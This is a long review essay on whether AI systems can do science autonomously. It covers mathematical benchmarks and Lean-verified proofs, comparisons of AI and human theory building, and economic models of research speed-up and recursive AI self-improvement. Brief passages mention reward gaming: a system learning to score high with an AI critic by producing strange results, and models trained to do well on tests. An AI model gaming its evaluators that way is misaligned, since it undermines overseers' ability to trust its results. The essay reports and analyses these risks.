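Bisht and colleagues accept that AI is already useful as a "co-scientist" that works with people, but they argue that current agents are not built to carry out the whole process of natural science, from choosing the problem to reporting the result. Their claim excludes mathematics, where a program can check a proof in seconds. In natural science, making a new material can take months, and someone then has to work out what the result means.

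They object that AI encourages people to value what they can measure when choosing problems. For example, a program called MatterGen can propose materials with almost any property its users ask for. Battery researchers may ask for high conductivity because it is easy to measure, and neglect whether the material can be manufactured or recycled.

A study of 41.3 million papers found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.6% as AI spread. This narrowing is worrying, but people chose those topics, presumably because papers and citations help their careers, so it isn't evidence that a machine would choose badly.

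Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that AI is superb at exploring the "adjacent possible", meaning extensions and combinations of existing ideas. The best human scientists, they argue, create new ways of framing a problem, as Newton and Einstein did. They are not generally sceptical of AI, and some of them built a research system called Denario.

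The examples show that people have made conceptual leaps, not that machines can't, and Jimenez and colleagues don't say what a machine would lack. Dunbar's recordings also suggest that new concepts can come from many small, ordinary steps. Even if Jimenez and colleagues are right, AI could speed up most research without making conceptual leaps, since in their view perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers only extend or recombine existing ideas.

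There is more direct evidence that AI systems tend to have similar ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four providers about 100 papers in materials science and biology, and asked each model for ten new hypotheses per paper. They then estimated how many of the hypotheses were really distinct:

| Source of the ten hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
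| Ten different models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Asking ten models instead of one therefore added less than one distinct idea. Bisht and colleagues suspect that the models propose similar ideas because companies train them to give answers that human raters prefer, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. It also compares the models only with each other, and ten scientists who had just read the same paper might have proposed similar extensions too.

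Science depends on disagreement. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have dismissed it. Many human experts did dismiss it, but Shechtman didn't, and he later won a Nobel Prize. A scientific community can recover from a mistake if some of its members don't share it, but a thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake unless their designers deliberately made them differ.

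Jedlička sounds much more optimistic than Bisht and colleagues, and claims that AI already performs "highly autonomous research activities". But in Jedlička's description, a person still defines the objective and supervises the work. Both give almost the same account of who currently chooses the problem, and they differ mainly in what they call autonomous.

Choosing a research goal is partly a matter of values rather than ability. Whether a battery should be cheaper, safer or easier to recycle depends on whose interests count and how much. A machine could work out the consequences of each option better than any committee, but people might still want to make the decision themselves.

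### Current systems, any machine, and credit

Several of these claims sound like permanent limits on machines but are really about current systems or about how people use the word "discovery":

| Claim | What it is about | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models only restate their training text | Models of 2024 that can't test their ideas | New results from systems that can, which already exist |
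| AI agents rarely revise their beliefs | Current agents | Agents that reliably change course when an experiment fails |
| Training data leaves out tacit knowledge and failures | Systems that learn from publications | Systems that learn from laboratory records or their own experiments |
| Past data can't establish causes without strong assumptions | Any machine, and any person | An error in the mathematics |
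| Only people can create new ways of framing a problem | Any machine | A machine's new framing that a whole field adopts |
| A discoverer needs competence or self-awareness | Credit | Clear cases of discovery without them |

Bisht and colleagues say they don't consider AI scientists impossible. They propose training on simulations, keeping a lasting record of what a system believes and how strongly, and registering every AI-generated hypothesis before anyone tests it, so that failures are recorded too. If these measures worked, most of their objections would no longer apply.

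Duede and Friedman consider another objection to crediting AI with discoveries, that a discoverer needs the standing to present a finding to other scientists. They answer that someone with no standing could still make a discovery, even if everyone ignored it. Ignaz Semmelweis came close to this when he found that handwashing reduced deaths in a maternity ward and the medical community rejected his work. Duede and Friedman grant that AI systems lack such standing today, but see this as a social convention that could change. They still don't think AI should win Nobel Prizes.

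Who gets the credit has little direct effect on the speed of research, but the abilities that philosophers ask for are useful to researchers. When scientists have to explain why a finding matters, their colleagues can decide quickly whether to look into it. If AI systems produced thousands of findings without reliably explaining which ones mattered, people would have to sort through them, and that could become another bottleneck.

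## Tests of AI systems against human researchers

Researchers can test some of these claims directly, and mathematics is the easiest place to start because a computer can check a proof. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, includes a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. This makes it an unusually strict automatic evaluator, but someone has to state the problem in Lean first, and if they state it incorrectly, Lean can accept a proof that doesn't solve the intended problem.

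### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 problems posed or popularized by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about.

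*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a more careful test, which Epoch AI released in September 2026. From the conjectures still open in August 2026, Bloom chose the 68 he found most interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model receives each conjecture in Lean and must prove or disprove it. The model can run code and search 476,000 mathematics papers, but it has no internet access. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of compute and 72 hours.

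GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two of the 68. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. At $300 an attempt, Astra's two solutions cost about $10,000 each, including the failed attempts. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but that attempt cost $405, which was over budget, so Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it.

They then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or different tools. Across all the attempts, it solved five:

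| Conjecture | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra solved two of the conjectures on every attempt and never solved most of them, so its success seems to depend more on the problem than on luck. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved.

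Conjecture 1, which Erdős made in 1931 at the age of 18, is about sets of numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. For a set of n numbers, starting at 1 and doubling each time gives a largest number of half of 2ⁿ, and the best earlier method reduced this to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős thought the largest number could never be below some fixed percentage of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can be below any percentage if the set is large enough, though the proof doesn't say how large.

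The scores may understate what the models can do, because a model might find an argument but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page AI proof of another Erdős problem that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean, mainly because it relied on a theorem nobody had yet formalized.

### Problems that people had already solved

It's hard to say how people would do on Epoch's test. People score zero by definition, because Bloom left out every problem that someone had solved, but they also never worked under a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

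The First Proof project has the opposite bias because it uses only problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research and whose solutions they have not published. In the first round, in February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years before the mathematicians who set them found solutions. Scientific American reported that several AI answers looked credible at first, but that experts soon began to question them.

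Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round, in which the organizers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty experts reviewed 39 proofs double-blind, with two or three reviewers per proof. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This rate is much higher than on the Erdős problems, but the known proofs were short, and the seven include successes from all four systems combined.

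### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by another unreleased model. They cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27%. That would be about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the 4,000.

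We can't compare this 6% with Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems itself and published only the results it considered significant. But some of the 372 were also in Epoch's set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, many of them through this release.

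The company says the average result took as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, the total cost per result, including failures, was about eleven times as much. That is similar to the $10,000 that each of Astra's solutions cost in the official run.

Some of the manuscripts are about algorithms. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, including a claimed method for multiplying two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. Strassen's method takes about n^2.81, and repeating AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method takes about n^2.79. The claimed method would be a large theoretical gain, but its constant factors may make it impractical, as with some earlier fast methods.

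Other results limit what better algorithms could achieve. One manuscript presents a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If the proof is correct, and if P and NP are different, as most computer scientists assume, then for many optimization problems no fast algorithm can get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard technique does. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists heard rumours of an AI proof and rushed to publish their own milestone result first.

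About 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the mistakes, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

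Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. These failures would help show what sort of problem is still too hard.

### What a Lean check leaves to people

A proof can pass Lean's check even when the Lean statement misstates the original problem. Most of Epoch's statements come from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of unsolved problems written in Lean. By October 2026 the collection held 3,604 statements, and its organizers had made 511 corrections to wrongly stated problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes one problem whose wording mentions the "density" of a set without saying which kind. An AI agent disproved the conjecture for one kind of density and proved it for another, and a third version is still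 open, so someone had to decide which version Erdős meant.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people put into Lean and reviewed by hand. AI models then looked for discrepancies and found mistakes in 11 of the Lean statements. In seven other cases, they found that the theorem was false as published because the paper had left out an assumption.

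The Lean proof may also differ from the one in the paper. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone learning from the paper would then be studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

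Even several AI reviewers can miss an error when there is no Lean proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking tool called OSVerify, which found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, an AI model repaired a faulty proof and three AI reviews found nothing wrong with the repaired proof, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it.

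Lean also doesn't help anyone understand the result. The day after the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the proofs appeared to have been understood yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the AI's proof full of references to earlier work, with no explanation of why they helped.

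Mathematicians can accept a result without this understanding. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, has a sound mathematical basis. Five physicists assessed it for about two weeks and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean statement described the right problem, and they relied on the software to check the proof, which is about a million lines of code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version.

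If this change in what people have to do becomes normal, checking a result could take days instead of months or years, and people would understand it later or not at all. Mathematicians might sometimes be able to build on a result without understanding it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that one of OpenAI's October results had simplified his own work, though he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

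### Theories about inequality research

A social science theory is harder to judge than a proof because no program can check whether it is good. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 language models with 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students. The task was to explain what kinds of academic paper discuss racial or gender inequality.

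The participants received a list of features, such as the estimated share of female authors and whether a paper had appeared in a social science journal. They predicted which features would matter most, which pairs of features would matter in combination, and in which direction. They also wrote a theory to explain their predictions. Li and colleagues compared the predictions with patterns that a machine-learning analysis had found in a large collection of papers. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is the score expected from random guessing.

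| Prediction | Average person | Average model | All people combined | All models combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single features, racial inequality | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Single features, gender inequality | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Pairs of features, racial inequality | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

Both groups did about as well as chance on pairs of features for gender inequality. The 17 people who had published on inequality did slightly better, averaging 0.12.

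The average model was therefore as good as the average person or better. But combining predictions helped people much more than it helped the models. On single features for racial inequality, it raised people's score by 0.17 and the models' by only 0.06, which put people clearly ahead. Groups of equal size gave the same pattern for single features, so the larger number of people wasn't the only reason. Averaging cancels errors only when the errors differ, and people's predictions were on average 86% more varied than the models'.

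People's theories also varied more than the models'. When Li and colleagues used a program that places similar texts close together, people's explanations were on average 2.2 times as far apart as the models'. Bisht and colleagues, who found that models from different companies propose similar hypotheses, had no such comparison with people. Differences in writing style could explain some of the distance, but not why people's predictions also varied more.

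Despite their variety, people still shared some mistakes. Only 18 of the 98 participants, human or AI, identified the share of female authors as a predictor of whether a paper discussed racial inequality, although it was among the strongest predictors. Most people and models apparently treated only race-related features as relevant.

### Ratings and revisions

Two senior academics rated a random sample of the theories without knowing who or what had written them. They rated the models' theories higher than those written by the doctoral students or the senior researchers. An AI rater that read all the theories largely agreed with the two academics.

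The models' theories were also longer and more complicated. A typical one had about seven causal links and five hidden variables, compared with about five links and two hidden variables in a typical human theory. More complicated theories tended to get higher ratings but didn't predict the data any better, and Li and colleagues call the complexity partly "ornamental". If experts reward complexity for its own sake, a system trained on their ratings could learn to produce impressive theories instead of accurate ones.

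The participants then saw the actual results and could revise their theories. The models changed theirs 42% more than people did, but the size of a model's revision was almost unrelated to how wrong its prediction had been. People revised most when their predictions had been worst. This seems more sensible, and it resembles what Dunbar saw in laboratories, where scientists took some surprises much more seriously than others.

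The study tested only part of theory building, because people had made the problem fairly well-defined before the test began. A separate panel had chosen the features and how to measure them, and Li and colleagues had chosen the question and the data. The patterns are also only correlations, so a theory could predict them well and still be wrong about the causes.

### Systems that run psychology experiments

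Some newer systems also design the experiments. Li and colleagues describe two, AUTOCOG and Auto-Psych, that plan psychology studies, recruit people online and analyse the results largely without human help. For example, the systems have rediscovered and improved on known explanations of what makes a series of coin tosses look random. Nobody has compared them with human psychologists working on the same question.

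Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an automated science of the mind*, describe how such a system might choose what to study next. Always choosing the most informative experiment often leads to odd but dull cases, so they propose adding an AI critic that scores how interesting each result is, based partly on whether it is new and whether a simple principle explains it. They admit that the system could learn to get high scores from the critic by producing strange results of little substance.

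They also expect people to keep choosing the questions and the range of experiments that the system can express, because "no search procedure can discover what the representation forbids." A system that can describe only choices between gambles, for example, could not propose a study of how people recognize faces. This is a proposal rather than a test, and a later system might learn to extend its own range. The tests in this section don't show whether a system can choose its own questions or range, because people decided what counted as an answer in all of them.

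### Evaluators, time and novelty

People may keep an advantage where there is no automatic evaluator, though the theory study gives only mixed support for this, because the models scored higher in the blind ratings. The lack of an evaluator has a clearer effect on how much work it takes to check results, which makes a low success rate a much bigger problem. Nobody had to read Astra's 172 failed attempts in the last row of the table, because Lean accepted none of them. More than half of OpenAI's October results had no complete Lean proof, so experts have to read those to find the bad ones.

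Task length seems to matter less than one might expect, at least in mathematics. Astra's solutions, including the one to a problem open since 1931, took between 5 and 84 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the Navier–Stokes solution took 88 hours to find and another 17 to write in Lean and check. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, mathematicians lacked labour more than ideas, and AI supplied that labour.

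This probably doesn't carry over to laboratory science, where long tasks often involve waiting for physical experiments. None of the mathematical tests did.

Novelty is the hardest of the three to assess. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved by August 2026 were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques, but that a few were famous problems that many people had worked on. Some of the October results also seem to combine existing ideas, though such combinations can still produce results that experts did not expect. One of the October results proves part of what the Riemann hypothesis says about prime numbers. Its main contribution, according to the manuscript, was to make two existing methods work together, yet the mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that no one had ever imagined proving this result without also proving the whole hypothesis.

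In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times article, says researchers have since verified the proof but doesn't explain how. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the result largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built.

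It is difficult to say how much such a system adds to the work it draws on. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on Navier–Stokes, and they alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Outsiders can't divide the credit without a full record of what the model received, and the company published the prompts for only ten of its October results. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) has begun to look for new ideas in 38 of the 372 groups of results, but calls the judgements of novelty provisional.

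The mass gap, the second half of the Yang–Mills problem, could help test whether AI depends on ideas that people have already had. There is no equivalent of Balaban's work to start from, and Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If AI solved it soon, the claim that AI only finishes what people have begun would look much weaker.

Measuring how well AI systems find new questions would require a different test. Bloom and Adamczewski point out that their benchmark measures whether a system can solve problems, not whether it can find them. The mathematician Daniel Litt says that in his own work, finding the right statement is often much harder than proving it. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model already finds some of its own problems. Infobae reports that they doubt anyone at the company would have thought of some of the questions it answered, which were very specific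 or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when a journalist asked. If the company revealed where its 4,000 problems came from, mathematicians could compare those people chose with any the model chose, and judge which were more worth solving.

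## Models of how faster research tasks change the pace of progress

An AI system that proves theorems or tunes code speeds up only some research tasks. Amdahl's law gives a first estimate of how much this speeds up a whole field, but it doesn't account for laboratories spending the money saved on one task on another. Each discovery can also make the next one harder to find, or provide a better tool for finding it. Economists have built models that include these effects.

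### Jones's model of a research budget

The economist Benjamin Jones models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget among many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. "Machines" includes microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The effect of better AI depends on how many tasks it takes over, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

Jones measures the strength of bottlenecks with a number, θ. If θ were 1, a laboratory could make up for doing no experiments by doing more theory. If θ is below zero, complete failure at any one task stops all progress, and the lower θ is, the more the weakest tasks hold back the rest. When AI improves, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

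[λ^(−b) × s × (1 − ρ(1 − γ)) / γ + ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/b), with b = θ / (θ − 1)

where

- s is the share of the budget that went on machines before the improvement
- γ is the share of tasks that machines did before it
- ρ is the fraction of people's tasks that people keep
- λ is the factor by which machines become more productive.

The first term in the brackets represents the tasks that machines do, and the second represents the tasks that people still do. As AI gets better, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second stays the same.

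Jones's main examples use θ = −1, which makes b equal to 1/2. Wages are about two-thirds of research spending, so he sets s to 1/3, and he assumes machines do half of the tasks. If these machines became infinitely productive but took over no new tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, removing a third of the work would make progress only 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory gains another factor of 1.5 by moving the money it saves to the remaining tasks.

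Jones contrasts software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, with drug development, where much of it is experiments. He gives no figures for either, so the ones here are only illustrations. Suppose machines become 100 times as productive in both fields. In software, AI also takes over 90% of people's tasks. In drug development it takes over 25%, because people still have to handle animals, run clinics and treat the patients in trials. The formula gives:

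Software: (0.1 × 1/3 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 2/3)⁻² = 0.13⁻² ≈ 59

Drug development: (0.1 × 1/3 × 1.25 + 0.75 × 2/3)⁻² = 0.54⁻² ≈ 3.4

With infinitely productive machines, the factors would be 225 and 4. Drug development is therefore already close to its limit in this example. Even more intelligent AI would add little, but AI that took over more of the tasks would add a lot. The results also depend on θ:

| Strength of bottlenecks | Software | Drug development |
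| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker (θ = −1/2) | 119 | 4.9 |
| Jones's usual value (θ = −1) | 59 | 3.4 |
| Strongest possible (θ = −∞) | 14 | 2.0 |

The figures for drug development are probably too high. They are calculated as if all the machines, including the scanners and centrifuges, became 100 times as productive. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks and the other equipment stays the same, the figure of 3.4 falls to about 2.1. The formula also measures progress per dollar, not per year. A company that saves money on chemistry can run more clinical trials at once, but it can't make a five-year trial finish sooner.

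The evidence for θ = −1 is indirect. In an earlier study, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ in hundreds of fields and found a median of about −1, but they looked at how results varied with the people on a team, not with the machines. Jones adds that his computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly that much. This is a fair point, though economists may have used their computers to study larger questions rather than to answer the old ones sooner.

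If θ is −1, progress can't become ten times as fast until AI takes over about half of people's tasks, however intelligent it is. Jones also expects bottlenecks between industries, since the slowest-improving ones hold back the economy. He points out that much smaller accelerations would still matter. If productivity grew by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as rich as they are now.

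### More researchers for each doubling of chip density

Jones's factors describe the initial jump in the pace of progress. The pace after that depends on whether further progress gets harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied this question across a range of industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (This Jones is Charles Jones, a different economist.) One of their examples is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity everywhere they looked, and concluded that exponential growth had continued only because research effort grew enough to offset them.

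If the 18-fold rise happened over about 22 doublings, each doubling needed about 14% more researchers than the one before. Suppose AI suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, effort then stayed flat, and ten times the effort meant ten times the pace. A doubling would take about ten weeks at first instead of two years. But each later doubling would take 14% longer, so after about 13 years the pace would be back to one doubling every two years. In those 13 years, the chip industry would have made as much progress as in 35 years at the old pace.

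The same figures show how a feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Chip density doubled 22 times, an increase of about four million-fold, while the number of researchers grew only 18-fold. If denser chips could have done the research themselves, progress would have accelerated. They couldn't, but better AI might be able to do AI research.

### How quickly AI training becomes more efficient

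Judging whether AI could sustain its own progress requires knowing how fast AI software improves. Researchers usually measure this by comparing the training compute two models needed to reach the same level of ability. If a new model matches an old one with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Researchers call the actual compute multiplied by this gain "effective compute".

One way to estimate the yearly gain is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it over the years, and measure how fast the training compute needed to reach it fell. There are usually only a few models to compare, so one odd pair can ruin the estimate. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Sustained for a year, a fivefold monthly gain would compound to a 244-million-fold gain.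 Fitting a statistical model to many AI models at once gives steadier results but requires more assumptions.

In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency in pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, had tripled every year. Their December 2025 estimate was a sixfold gain a year, with a range from 2 to 50 times across families of models. By February 2026 Ho's best guess for all stages of training was a tenfold gain a year, again with a range from 2 to 50 times.

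Ho acknowledges that one of his models assumed all companies had equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated gain up to nine times smaller. Ho also notes that companies publish little of their data about the later stages of training, and that some train their models to do well on the tests. He still thinks a gain of several times a year is likely, because quite different methods point to it.

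### Where the efficiency gains came from

If training efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown about a million times in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' algorithms aren't that different. He suspects that better data explains much of the gain. For example, because it learned from a larger model, the small model DistilBERT kept 97% of that model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

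Another explanation is that a few improvements become more valuable as companies use more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that Ho discusses, compared a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³, the gain is more than 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

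The extrapolation goes about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, so the exact figure is doubtful. But the result fits the pattern in Sherry and Thompson's survey, where better algorithms helped most on the largest problems. If the figure is roughly right, companies got much of the measured progress by buying more compute to run a few good ideas, and a machine that produced new ideas faster would not necessarily repeat that progress.

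In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in reply that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have found different improvements. This would weaken the objection, but nobody has shown that enough such improvements exist.

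### A software feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI could do all of AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. More efficient software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would improve the software further. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones would be harder to find.

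The balance depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Call this number r. If r is more than 1, progress accelerates. Forethought estimates that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months. If the first doubling after full automation also took six months, a simple version of the model would give these times:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
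| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than two years, so something outside the model would have to stop the process. But even a few of these doublings could be important. With full automation, the first doubling might also take much less than six months, because companies could run far more AI researchers than the number of human researchers they now employ.

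Forethought compared the growth in efficiency with the growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that r is probably above 1. Ho reports that some published estimates are above 1 and others are below it. He thinks they are too low to the extent that they assume efficiency only triples each year, but too high because they include gains that came from more training compute rather than from researchers. He now considers a runaway loop less likely than he did before, but doesn't rule it out.

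### Experiments that need compute

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so a million AI researchers who shared today's chips might spend most of their time waiting. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

Forethought acknowledges this, and also that training each new generation of AI could take months. It replies that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. This argument works if small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models, but Ho describes many improvements that look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, though the technique became very important for later models. Even AI researchers with excellent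 research taste would probably need some very large experiments.

It isn't clear how strong this bottleneck is. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace compute with researchers, but their results were inconclusive.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a small public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives some idea of how much work it takes to speed up training. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast, and that METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, estimated about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. A 33-fold speedup is about 350 compounding gains of 1%, so the total would be around 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person.

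METR also gave the task to six AI models, which started from a version that people had already heavily optimized. Agents have made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick only the low-hanging apples.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's current strength, before full automation. By their figures, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They also assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, since both have roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research effort, which means about 15% more effort per point.

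The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Doubling efficiency would then multiply research effort by only about 1.5, and the acceleration would fade.

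This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows the strength of the loop for different input values, and the loop sustains itself if its strength is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues use the values in the first column and the last row. The two lower productivity gains are the ends of the range in a METR survey of technical workers.

| Productivity gain over the 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Grows sixfold | Grows tenfold |
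| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.18 |

Only the most optimistic combination is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and faster staff don't raise research effort by the same factor when compute is also an input. So "not yet" seems the best reading. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones. Two members of the team wrote for METR (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for each possible bottleneck isn't overwhelming.

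### Company measures of AI-led research

AI companies have also published their own measures. Anthropic says its staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that can edit entire files. Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This is twice the productivity gain the staff reported, so even by their own account, much of the extra code did not produce extra progress.

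In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It also reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

These two findings are compatible in Jones's model. If AI took over 26% of people's tasks and did them as well as machines do their current tasks, the formula with his usual values gives a speedup of only 1.2. Machines would also have to become nearly four times as productive to double the pace. The comparison is rough because leading work under supervision is not the same as taking it over.

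OpenAI claimed in the same month to have built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Even if the claim is correct, people still set the priorities and choose the problems.

Spending on AI has risen much faster than any measure of results. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably find the models useful, but the chart doesn't measure how much faster their projects went.

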